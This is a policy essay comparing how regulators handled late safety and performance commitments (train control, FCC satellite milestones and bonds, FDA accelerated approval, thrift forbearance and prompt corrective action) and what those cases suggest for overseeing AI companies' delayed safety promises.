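This doesn't mean Congress should have refused the extension. By the autumn of 2015 no penalty could have made most railroads finish within months, and without an extension the government would have had to fine nearly all of them or stop the trains. The slow start before 2015, when the law set a final deadline but no earlier ones with consequences, probably did more damage than the extension. Still, the people on that train bore a risk that Congress had allowed to continue. A regulator who grants extra time should ask for an easier precaution in the meantime, such as lower speeds before dangerous curves. For an AI company that is late in securing its models,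 the equivalent might be to keep the most capable model in fewer data centres until the work is done.

### Why satellite companies had to prove they would build

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites and the radio spectrum they use. A company can benefit from a licence without ever building anything, because the licence can keep competitors out. In a 2015 order, the FCC defined this practice, which it calls warehousing, as holding such rights without intending to bear the cost and risk of building and running a satellite, or without being "fully committed to doing so". This is similar to an AI company stalling on its safety commitments.

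Until then, a company had to meet interim milestones by signing a firm construction contract, completing a detailed design review, starting construction and finally launching the satellite. These steps differ a great deal as evidence. A satellite in orbit is hard to fake. A contract may have an escape clause, so somebody has to read it closely to decide whether it is firm. A design review shows that engineers have done serious work, but the company can still abandon the design.

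The FCC dropped most of the interim steps in 2015 and relied more on a bond, as part of a revision meant to streamline its rules and speed up deployment, according to its *Comprehensive Review of Licensing and Operating Rules for Satellite Services* (2016). The same order required another bond from companies at the earliest stage of an application. The FCC called that bond a "simple financial incentive" that made several more complicated safeguards unnecessary, which helps explain the appeal of bonds. One satellite company had argued that a fee of about $36,000 was enough to show that an applicant was serious, but the FCC disagreed and set the early bond at $500,000.

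It also barred a company from applying for another licence if the company had missed three milestones in three years and already had several applications or unbuilt systems. The company could still apply if it rebutted a presumption that it was speculating or showed that it was very likely to build.

### A bond that grows and a bond that shrinks

A licensee buys the bond from a surety company, which promises to pay the US Treasury if the licensee gives up or misses its milestone. A licensee that fails to post one within 30 days normally loses the licence automatically. For a group of satellites in low orbits, eCFR's *Surety bonds* (2026) gives the amount as:

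*A* = $1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × *D* / 2192

*D* is the number of days since the FCC granted the licence, up to 2,192 (six years). A company that gives up after one year owes about $1.67 million, after three years $3 million, and after six years $5 million.

The earlier rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Posting of bonds* (2014), set a flat $5 million bond. The growing bond is less costly for a company that fails honestly, because if it soon discovers its plan won't work, it can return the licence cheaply. A company owes more the longer it blocks others. But the change also cut the initial price of speculation from $5 million to $1 million, and each extra year adds only about $670,000, which may be a bargain for valuable spectrum.

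Experience seems to have confirmed this weakness. In the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), adopted in July, the agency concluded that the growing bond had not been particularly good at getting speculators to surrender licences, and had made it easier for them to apply. The new rules require $10 million at the start, but only from companies that want priority over later applicants in shared spectrum. The bond then shrinks as the satellites go up:

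*B* = $10,000,000 − $10,000,000 × *D* / (0.9 × *A*)

Here *D* is the number of satellites deployed and *A* the number authorised. A company with half its satellites in orbit still has about $4.4 million at risk, and one with 90% has none. The amount at risk under the new bond therefore falls as the company deploys satellites, whereas under the old bond it depended only on time.

A bond can also screen out companies that have no money. In July 2025 the FCC refused to waive the bond requirement for an aerospace start-up at the centre of an alleged $250 million fraud, which left the start-up's licence void (Foretek, 2025, *FCC Won't Waive Surety Bond For NGSO Satellites*). But a bond of this size is no obstacle to a rich company that doesn't intend to build.

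### Amazon's missed halfway mark

In July 2020 the FCC authorised a satellite broadband network, now called Amazon Leo, for Amazon, one of the richest licensees. After a small revision, the network was to have 3,232 satellites. Half of them, 1,616, had to be working by 30 July 2026 and the rest by 30 July 2029. The FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026) covers Amazon's request for more time.

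On 30 January 2026, six months before the deadline for the halfway mark, Amazon asked for a two-year extension or a waiver. It had launched 180 satellites and expected to have about 700 by July. It blamed a shortage of rockets, bad weather, technical problems and launch sites that gave priority to government missions. It said it had responded to the delays by changing launch companies, paying millions above the contract price to speed things up, and building a factory operation that could make 30 satellites a week. Its total investment was more than $10 billion.

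SpaceX, which runs the rival Starlink network, objected. It wanted the FCC to treat Amazon's late satellites as newcomers with lower priority, though it did not oppose the late launches themselves. SpaceX argued that other operators had planned on the FCC enforcing its deadlines, and that the delay would expose them to more interference. SpaceX had an obvious commercial interest, but the argument is reasonable, since leniency towards one company often harms its competitors.

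The FCC decided on 5 June. Normally, Amazon would have lost the right to launch any satellites not yet in orbit on 30 July. The FCC waived that penalty but imposed others:

- Satellites launched after 30 July temporarily lose their priority in shared spectrum.
- They regain it when Amazon reaches 1,616 satellites, or on 30 March 2028 if that comes first.
- Amazon can bring that date forward to 30 October 2027 by certifying that it has built all the satellites it needs for the halfway mark and secured the launches. The FCC may inspect them.
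- Amazon forfeits its bond if it misses the July date.
- The 2029 deadline for the whole network stays.

Under the formula, the bond was worth about $5 million. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon had 331 satellites in orbit in June, so it would have needed nearly 1,300 more in eight weeks to avoid forfeiting the bond. Amazon was also well short of its own January forecast.

The FCC wrote that Amazon's "actions have indicated an intention to deploy". This is hard to dispute, because a company that wanted only to block its rivals would not spend $10 billion on satellites and factories. But Amazon may still finish late. It added roughly 8 satellites a week between January and June, and it needs about 18 a week from June 2026 to complete the network by July 2029. Its factory could build that many, so meeting the deadline depends on how quickly Amazon can launch them.

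The FCC's decision was based partly on good faith and partly on its stated wish for a second large satellite network to compete with SpaceX. A small company with the same excuse and a less popular product might have been given less time. AI companies could get similar sympathy from governments eager to use their models, which is a reason to publish the conditions for extra time before anyone asks for it.

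The penalty was better designed than a simple fine because Amazon temporarily loses something it values and can win it back early by doing what it promised. The FCC's July rules extend a similar approach to other companies that hold priority. A company that misses its halfway milestone can keep building, but its whole network moves behind those that applied earlier in priority.

### Installed equipment and money at risk

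Money at risk is evidence of intent only if a stalling company would refuse to risk it. Suppose extra time is worth *v* to a company, the bond is *b*, and the company's chance of finishing is *q*. It will accept the bond if:

*v* > (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose a sincere company has a 90% chance of finishing and a stalling one has a 10% chance. On a $5 million bond, the sincere company expects to lose $500,000 and the stalling one $4.5 million. If the extra time is worth $2 million to each, only the sincere company accepts, so accepting is good evidence of sincerity. If the time is worth $50 million to each, both accept and the regulator learns nothing. The bond would then have to be between about $56 million and $500 million to separate them.

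Amazon's bond was one two-thousandth of the $10 billion it had already invested, so it was almost no evidence either way. The investment was much better evidence because most of it went on things useful mainly for running a satellite network. Money spent on general-purpose assets would have counted for less. For example, an AI company that buys more chips "for safety research" can use them next month to train a bigger model.

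Another advantage of installed equipment over a bond is that it already does part of the job, while a forfeited bond goes to the Treasury and protects nobody. But equipment can be misleading, because a company may finish the visible part and leave the difficult part undone, as the commuter railroads' 2018 figures suggest. It is probably best to require the equipment first, then make the company put money or a privilege at risk for the remaining work.

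### AI commitments with countable parts

Train control and satellite networks each have a fixed total to complete (57,536 miles of track and 3,232 satellites), so anyone can calculate how much is left. Some AI safety commitments can have fixed totals too.

| Commitment | What a regulator could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model files from theft | Data centres and staff accounts under the new controls, out of all those with access to the files | Whether a skilled thief could still get in |
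| Test models before release | Models with a dated test report, out of all models in use, including internal ones | Whether the tests would reveal a new danger |
| Admit an external auditor | Records supplied, out of records requested | Whether the auditor asked for the right ones |
| Report incidents | Incidents reported on time, out of those in the company's logs | Incidents that nobody noticed |

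The total has to come from a source other than the company's publicity. An observer who counted only the incidents OpenAI had published would have missed about two-thirds of those it admitted to California. The total can also change, and the milestone should reflect that. If a company secures all ten of its data centres and then opens five more without securing them, the share it has secured falls from 100% to 67%.

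For security commitments, a regulator could copy the railroad conditions quite closely. Before granting six more months, it could require the company to have bought the equipment, hired and trained the staff, and run the new controls in at least one data centre while outsiders tried to break in. The extra time would cover only the remaining sites. A bond could shrink as each site passed, though it would have to be far larger than $10 million to matter to a leading AI company. A temporary loss of privilege might work better, such as requiring a company that missed its date to get a regulator's approval for each new release until it caught up.

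Other promises have no obvious units. A company can't be 60% finished with keeping its models under human control, and nobody can measure whether it is three-quarters of the way to an acceptable risk of enabling a biological attack. If a company promises to pause when safeguards fall behind, there is nothing to count until they do. Splitting such promises into artificial units would mostly produce milestones chosen because they are easy to count.

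Companies can still set dates for the work behind these promises. A company that cannot yet measure deception could commit to run a particular experiment by March, let outsiders repeat it, and publish the result even if the method fails. That would show whether the company is trying, much as progress reports do for an unfinished drug trial, but not how close it is to succeeding.

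## Drugs approved before the confirming trial is finished

Railroads had to install most of their safety system before they could get their final two-year extension, but drug companies can sell some medicines before proving that they work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed this since 1992 under a procedure called accelerated approval, which it created during the AIDS crisis, when long trials were keeping new treatments from dying patients. An AI company that releases a model before finishing the safety work it promised is in a similar position.

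A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. Under accelerated approval, it can instead show an effect on an earlier indicator that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. A cancer drug might shrink tumours, for example, years before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The drug must treat a serious disease and offer something that existing treatments don't. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to check the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

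Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. They also cite a finding that half of all accelerated approvals up to 2021 had become full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. But once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the confirming trial quickly, because the trial costs money and might show that the drug doesn't work.

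### Seven labels for an unfinished promise

The FDA tracks these trials, and other studies that companies owe it after approval, with seven labels. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* defines them.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | The study has not started, and its planned start date has not passed |
| Ongoing | The study is on or ahead of its original schedule |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule |
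| Terminated | The company ended the study early and has not yet sent a final report |
| Submitted | The company has sent a final report, and the FDA has not yet ruled on it |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has reviewed the report and agrees that the company did what it promised |
| Released | The FDA has freed the company from the promise because the study is no longer feasible or would no longer be useful |

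According to FDA's *Reports on the Status of Postmarketing Study Commitments* (2006), the company picks a status label for each promise in a yearly report, and the FDA changes the label if the evidence doesn't support it. Only the FDA can decide that a promise is fulfilled or released.

A company may revise its dates if it gives reasons, but the FDA still judges the study against the original schedule, and each report must show both the original and revised dates. Otherwise a company could move every deadline just before missing it and never count as late. The rule's one weakness is that a study loses the "delayed" label if it catches up in its next phase. By law, the label and the reasons for any failure to carry out the study are public.

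The labels are reliable only if someone checks them. The FDA hired a consulting firm, Booz Allen Hamilton, to review the studies that were still open in September 2007. According to the FDA, the share labelled as pending fell from 63% to 14% after the first review, and the share labelled as delayed rose from 7% to 15%. Companies had already sent in final reports for about half of the studies, though the old labels had put that share at 14%. Lachman Consultants quote FDA figures showing that in fiscal year 2021 companies failed to send 54 of the 566 status reports due for one large group of drugs.

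### How many trials were late

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late.

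The 35 approvals with overdue trials were a third of the unfinished cases but only about one in eight of all the approvals. Some of the others may also have run late, because the count leaves out trials that finished after their deadline. Medicare and Medicaid, the government's two big health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021.

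The inspector general named two common causes of delay, according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag*. The usual treatment for a disease may change during the trial, or the drug may change owners. A company can't control changes in treatment, but it can control whether it sells a drug. Even after a sale, the buyer may sincerely want to finish a trial that the seller neglected.

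### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already given birth prematurely. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial with 463 women, in which 36.3% of those who got the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those who got a placebo. The trial had not shown that fewer babies died or fell ill, which was the benefit that mattered, so the company had to test that in a second trial.

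The second trial had 1,708 participants and produced its results in 2019. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* gives the rate of early birth as 11% with the drug and 11.5% without it. Serious problems in newborns were slightly more common with the drug (5.6% against 5.0%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to the same review, the trial recruited poorly in the United States because doctors were already prescribing Makena. Only 22% of the participants were American, and 61% came from Russia and Ukraine.

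The drug stayed on sale for years after this result. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) gives most of the dates.

| Stage | Length | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|
| Approval (3 February 2011) to trial result (2019) | About eight years | Poor recruitment in the United States |
| Result to proposed withdrawal (5 October 2020) | At least nine months | The FDA weighed the two conflicting trials |
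| Proposal to the grant of a hearing (18 August 2021) | Ten months | The company asked for 30 extra days to send its data; the FDA then took eight months to grant the hearing |
| Grant to hearing (17 October 2022) | Fourteen months | Disputes over documents, drafting of questions and selection of an expert committee |
| Hearing to withdrawal (6 April 2023) | Under six months | Witten's report, final arguments and the decision |

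The failed trial did not automatically end the drug's approval. The company exercised its right to a hearing, but the FDA's own procedure took up most of the 30 months between the proposal to withdraw approval and the withdrawal. A slow regulator can therefore give a company as much extra time as a lenient one.

The company's behaviour is harder to interpret. Makena had five owners between 2011 and 2023. The last, Covis, agreed that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit. It argued that the women in that trial had been at lower risk, and it offered a new analysis with a new measure, in which those with the worst recent history seemed to benefit. The FDA's drug centre ran the same analysis on a similar group from the first trial and did not get the same result. Like xAI's exception for coding models, the new measure appeared only after the old one had given an unfavourable result.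 The expert committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed the benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug to be effective.

Covis also proposed another trial, which FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) calls infeasible while Makena remained approved. That objection seems decisive, because the previous trial had recruited badly in the United States and keeping the drug on sale while waiting for better evidence would have made that evidence nearly impossible to collect.

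Covis later offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily if it could wind down sales first. Pink Sheet's *Makena* reports that the FDA's drug centre refused because a formal order would be more certain and would also remove the generic versions. This doesn't prove that Covis was stalling, since some independent doctors also wanted to keep the drug. But Covis could keep selling Makena while the argument continued, so a stalling company would have acted in much the same way.

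### Starting the trial before approval

Congress changed the rules in December 2022, too late to affect Makena's case. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. It can also set conditions for the trial. The law's examples, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence* (2025), are enrolment targets, the study protocol and milestones, including a completion date. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. If a company fails to pursue the trial with due diligence, which includes meeting those conditions, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug.

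The law did not define "underway", and the FDA began applying the term before explaining it. In March 2024 it turned down a Regeneron cancer drug because of the state of enrolment in the drug's confirmatory trials. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’* reports a Regeneron executive's complaint that the industry needed to know what the term meant. The complaint was fair, because companies can't plan to meet a standard that hasn't been defined.

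The FDA answered ten months later. Under FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a trial generally counts as under way if:

- its target completion date is consistent with diligent work
- the company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time
- it has begun to enrol participants

A preliminary phase, such as one to find the right dose, doesn't count as enrolment. The company proposes benchmarks in advance, such as the number of participants or active hospitals. If it misses one, the FDA considers its reasons and its plan to catch up before deciding on approval. The document is non-binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in May 2026.

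The FDA may even require full enrolment before approval if it expects recruitment to become especially hard afterwards. Some made-up numbers show why. If a trial needs *N* participants, has *E* on the day of approval and recruits *r* a month, enrolment will take another:

(*N* − *E*) / *r* months

Suppose a trial needs 600 people and recruits 25 a month, but recruitment halves once patients can get the drug from their own doctor. With 150 people enrolled at approval, the remaining recruitment time rises from 18 months to 36. With 450 enrolled, it rises only from 6 months to 12.

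### Whether delays have shortened

Cancer drugs with accelerated approval now reach full approval or withdrawal sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time from accelerated to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. The reform can't explain much of this change, because most of the second period came before it. The recent averages may also be too low. If the analysis grouped drugs by the year of their accelerated approval, it could count a drug approved in 2023 only if its trial had finished within two years, so drugs with slower trials would still be missing.

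There is more direct evidence for starting early. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Says Confirmatory Trials Should Start Before Accelerated Approval* reports FDA data showing that cancer drugs reached full approval nearly two years sooner if the trial was already under way at accelerated approval. MedPath's *Study Highlights Delays in Confirmatory Studies for Accelerated FDA Approvals* describes a study in which companies missed the FDA's deadline for 37% of the trials under way at approval and 61% of those that started later. Some of that gap is probably due to differences between companies, since a well-organised company is more likely both to start early and to finish on time.

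Withdrawals have sped up too, though the evidence is limited because companies have contested only three. Under the old rules, withdrawing approval of Avastin for breast cancer took 11 months, and withdrawing Makena took 30. Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, took seven months to withdraw under the new rules. Avastin's case suggests that the old procedure did not have to be as slow as it was for Makena.

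### The case for patience

Some trials are slow for honest reasons. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that damages the heart, so it is hard to find participants for any trial of a treatment. Stealth BioTherapeutics, a small company with a drug for the disorder, had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. A strict rule that the trial must come before approval would have blocked that plan. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the company had until early 2026 to begin enrolment. The draft guidance allows such exceptions for very rare diseases.

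Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's senior cancer official, had less sympathy for companies in this position. He told a conference that the agency gets into trouble with firms that may lack the money and want to get a "foot in the door" with a very small study, which "puts the patient at risk". Both views are reasonable. A company that can't afford the trial may be sincere, but its sincerity doesn't help patients if the trial never happens.

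Withdrawing a drug can also do harm. Makena was the only approved drug for its purpose, and RAPS (2020) quotes doctors who warned that removing it would leave a very vulnerable group of women with "absolutely no available therapeutic option". The FDA replied that it had found no group that benefited, and the drug carried risks, including blood clots. This weakens the doctors' argument, because an ineffective drug is of little use as an option. Their argument would be strong for a drug whose trial was merely late, since a delay doesn't show that the drug is ineffective.

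Withdrawing a drug suddenly also causes problems. In 2025, after several patients had died of liver failure, the FDA acted outside its usual procedure and demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Parents protested, and the agency partly reversed its decision, letting patients who could still walk have the treatment.

Sarepta's older drugs are a better test of how long to wait for promised evidence. The FDA approved the first, Exondys 51, in 2016. Key FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise a missing muscle protein to at least 10% of its normal level, but in the trials the level stayed below 1%. By April 2026 Sarepta had missed the deadline for confirmatory results and was still selling the drug. Trials of two related drugs also ran late and, in November 2025, showed no significant benefit. Sarepta said it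 would seek full approval for both drugs anyway.

The late trials shouldn't count as fully independent failures, because they compete for the same small group of patients. Ten years is still a long time to sell a drug based on a 1% effect. Slow recruitment can explain why Sarepta's evidence came late, but not why the company wants full approval after the evidence came back negative.

### An AI model released before its safety work is done

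The FDA's labels would transfer to AI almost unchanged. The security goal that Anthropic postponed would have been labeled "delayed" once its original May deadline passed, even though Anthropic set a new date and gave a good explanation. When Anthropic reported in October that it had broadly achieved the goal, the label would have changed to "submitted" and stayed that way until somebody outside Anthropic agreed that the work was sufficient. The goal that Anthropic retired would be labeled "terminated", since only a regulator could call it "released".

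No regulator assigns such labels to AI companies, but an outside observer could keep a public list using the original dates. The list would cost little, and it would treat an honest delay fairly, because "delayed" describes only the schedule and the company's reasons would appear beside it. Somebody would have to check the entries regularly, as the 2007 backlog showed.

The rule about starting early also applies to AI commitments. Suppose a company wants to release a model before an external auditor has finished testing its security. A regulator could allow the release only if the auditor had already begun testing, the end date was realistic, and the company had supplied records fast enough to meet that date. A signed contract with the auditor would not be enough, just as a drug trial without participants is not under way. This requirement would have the most effect before the release, while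 the company still wants the regulator's permission.

However, releasing an AI model hinders later testing less than approving a drug does. Because Makena was already on the market, it was hard to find women willing to risk getting a placebo. Anyone with access to an AI model can still test it after release, and wide use may reveal faults that the company missed. So the main reason to insist that confirming tests start early is that the company's attention will move to its next model.

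A confirmatory trial can take three years because the drug won't change in that time. A leading AI model may be replaced much sooner, so a company could let each safety promise expire with the model it covered. The promise should pass to the successor and keep its original deadline.

An AI model should usually be easier to withdraw than a drug. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off and offer customers an older one, which is a better fallback than Makena's patients had. Businesses that had built products on the model would lose money, so the company should warn them at release that approval is provisional, as the FDA now expects drug labels to do. If the company lets people download the model, it can't take it back, so the case for finishing the safety work first is much stronger.

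The comparison is weakest on the justification for early release. Accelerated approval is for people with serious illnesses and few alternatives, who take a risk in the hope of benefiting themselves. Few new AI models meet a need that urgent, and a catastrophe would also hurt people who never used the model. The early indicators for AI are worse too. The FDA asks for evidence that an indicator is likely to predict the real outcome, and a large enough trial can then settle the matter by counting births or deaths. Nobody knows how well a good score on a safety test predicts that a model won't help cause a disaster, and no company can run a trial to confirm it.

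## Weak banks: open-ended patience and automatic limits

Unlike a drug whose maker puts off a trial, a failing bank often gets worse with delay, because its owners have a reason to use the extra time to take bigger risks. American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open in the 1980s, at great cost. In 1991 Congress passed a law that removed much of regulators' discretion to grant extra time.

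### How insolvent savings institutions stayed open

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages lasting decades. When interest rates soared around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. The industry lost $8.7 billion in 1981 and 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits.

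These losses used up most of the thrifts' capital, which is what an institution owns minus what it owes. This is the owners' money, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors. A thrift with $100 million in loans and $95 million in deposits has $5 million in capital, and becomes insolvent if it loses more than that. Across the industry, capital fell from 5.3% of assets in 1980 to 0.5% in 1982, by which time 415 thrifts were insolvent. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but the government fund that insured their deposits had only $6.3 billion.

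The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, relaxed its standards instead. It cut the minimum capital from 5% of insured deposits to 3% in two steps. It let a thrift that sold loans at a loss spread the loss over ten years and count the remaining loss as an asset in the meantime. Thrifts could also count a rise in the appraised value of their own premises as capital.

The most important change concerned takeovers. Suppose a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one with mortgages worth $80,000 and deposits of $100,000. The healthy thrift could record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill equaled 67% of the industry's reported capital.

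Many officials believed that the insolvencies existed only "on paper" and would disappear when interest rates fell. The Reagan administration also didn't want to alarm the public or spend the money. In *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, DeGennaro and Thomson (1992) describe the policy as a bet on interest rates that regulators' own interests made attractive. Rates did fall, and many thrifts returned to profit in 1983. But insolvent thrifts still held 35% of the industry's assets, and the Board had trouble acting against them because its enforcement relied on accounts that it had allowed to overstate their health.

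### Gambling for recovery

Suppose a thrift has assets worth $95 million and owes its depositors $100 million. If the regulator closes it, the owners get nothing and the insurance fund pays the missing $5 million. If it stays open, the owners could make a risky investment with a 25% chance of gaining $25 million and a 75% chance of losing $20 million. On average, that investment loses $8.75 million.

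| | Regulator closes the thrift now | Gamble succeeds (25%) | Gamble fails (75%) | Average result of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners receive | $0 | $20 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Insurance fund pays | $5 million | $0 | $25 million | $18.75 million |

The owners should still take it, because they have nothing left to lose. The insurance fund bears the losses, and depositors have little reason to object because the government guarantees their money.

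Owners may want to gamble even before they are insolvent. If *K* is their capital, *p* the chance of success and *G* the gain, and if failure would wipe them out, they expect to do better by gambling when *p*(*K* + *G*) is greater than *K*, which means:

*K* < *pG* / (1 − *p*)

With the numbers above, the limit is $8.3 million. Owners with $10 million of capital would refuse the investment, but owners with $5 million would accept it, so a regulator who waits until capital reaches zero has waited too long.

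Thrifts' assets grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985. Some thrifts invested in casinos and windmill farms, but loans to property developers probably caused most of the damage. Those loans could also make a thrift look profitable. If a developer wanted $1 million for two years, the thrift might lend $1.28 million and use the extra $280,000 to pay itself the interest and a fee. It could report the fee as income before the developer had repaid anything. At the fastest-growing thrifts, such fees accounted for nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984.

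Some owners were crooks, but the FDIC concludes that fraud was not widespread at most thrifts and that few thrifts had the expertise for this kind of lending. A sincere but inexperienced manager could lose as much money as one acting in bad faith, so judging good faith correctly would not have saved the insurance fund.

### The cost of waiting

Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the total cost for 1986 to 1995 at $152.9 billion, of which the public paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry the rest. Delay does not explain the whole difference between this figure and the $25 billion estimate for early 1983, because some thrifts that failed later were solvent then or did not yet exist.

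The Congressional Budget Office estimated that closing 1,130 thrifts cost $127 billion, and that $66 billion of this came from closing them late, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. The office compared the cost of closing each thrift with the estimated cost of closing it as soon as it became insolvent. DeGennaro and Thomson point out that this comparison leaves out insolvent thrifts that recovered. A stricter regulator would have paid to close those too, so the estimate may be too high.

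They avoided that problem by starting with the 952 thrifts that fell short of the capital standards at the end of 1979, whatever happened to them later. Closing them all in 1980 would have cost about $8.4 billion. By July 1992 regulators had directly closed 361 of them, at a cost of $20.3 billion in 1980 values, and more closures were to come. Another 186 were still independent, so patience did work for some. But delay had more than doubled the total cost, a result close to the Budget Office's.

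Extra time cost much less with mutual savings banks, which had the same trouble with interest rates but were insured by the FDIC. The FDIC closed some of them and gave others time, with limits on their growth and less use of accounting tricks. The FDIC is praising its own work when it credits those limits, but it cites a national commission that credited them too. The FDIC also had enough money to close banks, which made its threats believable.

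### Prompt corrective action

The 1991 law, called prompt corrective action, sorts banks and thrifts into five categories by capital, with tighter limits in each lower category. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the ratios in force at the time, two of which appear below. The first compares capital with risk-weighted assets, and the second compares it with all assets. A bank that fails either test drops to the lower category.

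| Category | Capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Capital, share of all assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | The same, plus limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 4% | A restoration plan, limits on growth, and no new branches or businesses without approval |
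| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 3% | The regulator must act, for example by making the bank sell shares, merge, shrink or dismiss managers; no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | 2% or less, by a stricter definition | Closure, normally within 90 days |

An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit its plan, and the regulator then has about 60 days to decide on it. Under the U.S. Code, the plan must list the steps the bank will take and the capital it will reach each year. The regulator may accept the plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions, is likely to work and would not appreciably increase the bank's risks, so a bank cannot propose to recover by making much riskier bets.

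Any company that controls the bank must also guarantee that the bank will follow the plan until the bank's capital has been adequate for four quarters in a row. The guarantee covers at most 5% of the bank's assets. If the bank does not submit an acceptable plan, or submits one but fails in any material respect to carry out the plan, the regulator can treat it as significantly undercapitalized even if its capital has not fallen further.

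The bank's intentions play no part in that decision. They do matter under *12 USC 4616*, a parallel law for housing-finance companies such as Fannie Mae. It allows the regulator to move a company to the lowest category if the company has not made "in good faith, reasonable efforts" to keep to its plan and schedule. This standard is more lenient toward a company that is late despite honest effort, but it also lets every late company argue that it made such an effort.

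At the lowest capital level, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and winds it up. The regulator can do something else only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that would be better. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank's capital is still critically low on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it reached this level, the regulator must close it. The only exception is a bank that has positive net worth, is following its plan, is reducing its share of bad loans, and is profitable or on a lasting upward trend. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

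The law therefore still permits extensions, but officials must sign a written justification for each one. Without it, a critically weak bank closes, whereas in the 1980s a thrift stayed open until an official acted to close it.

### The test of 2008

More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and 2010, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO examined the 569 banks whose capital fell below the required level between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every one cost the fund money. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the fund, and only 30 had recovered.

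Another 25 banks failed without ever showing up as undercapitalized. The median loss was 29.1% of assets for these banks and 27.7% for the 270 that had gone through prompt corrective action. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The law may still have helped, despite these disappointing results. Regulators told GAO that banks kept extra capital to stay clear of the limits, and that advance notice of a closure brought higher bids from buyers. A comparison of failed banks cannot measure the benefit of the extra capital, because it leaves out the banks that survived thanks to it.

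The main problem was that capital fell too late. A borrower usually misses payments for some time before the bank records a loss, and only the recorded loss reduces capital. In early 2007, troubled loans made up 1.29% of assets at banks that later failed, twice the share at healthy banks. A year later the figures were 4.54% and 1.25%. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalized, which left little time to carry out any plan.

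The Federal Reserve's inspector general also concluded that regulators had applied the law appropriately, but that the law's reliance on capital limited its effectiveness (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). In 1991, GAO's *Bank Supervision* had already recommended tripwires that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices before a bank's capital was gone.

### Automatic rules and discretion

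In the 2008 crisis, regulators often saw trouble before banks' capital fell, but their judgement did not reliably lead to action. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, for a median of 631 days. In many cases, regulators still took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days. The early warnings did not oblige them to act, and the rule that did was triggered by a fall in capital, which often came later.

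Congress had given regulators a way to act earlier. Another part of the 1991 law covers management, pay and loan quality, and lets regulators demand a plan from a bank that falls short. GAO found that they had made little use of it. Regulators can easily put off acting on an early warning when acting is optional, especially while the bank is still reporting profits.

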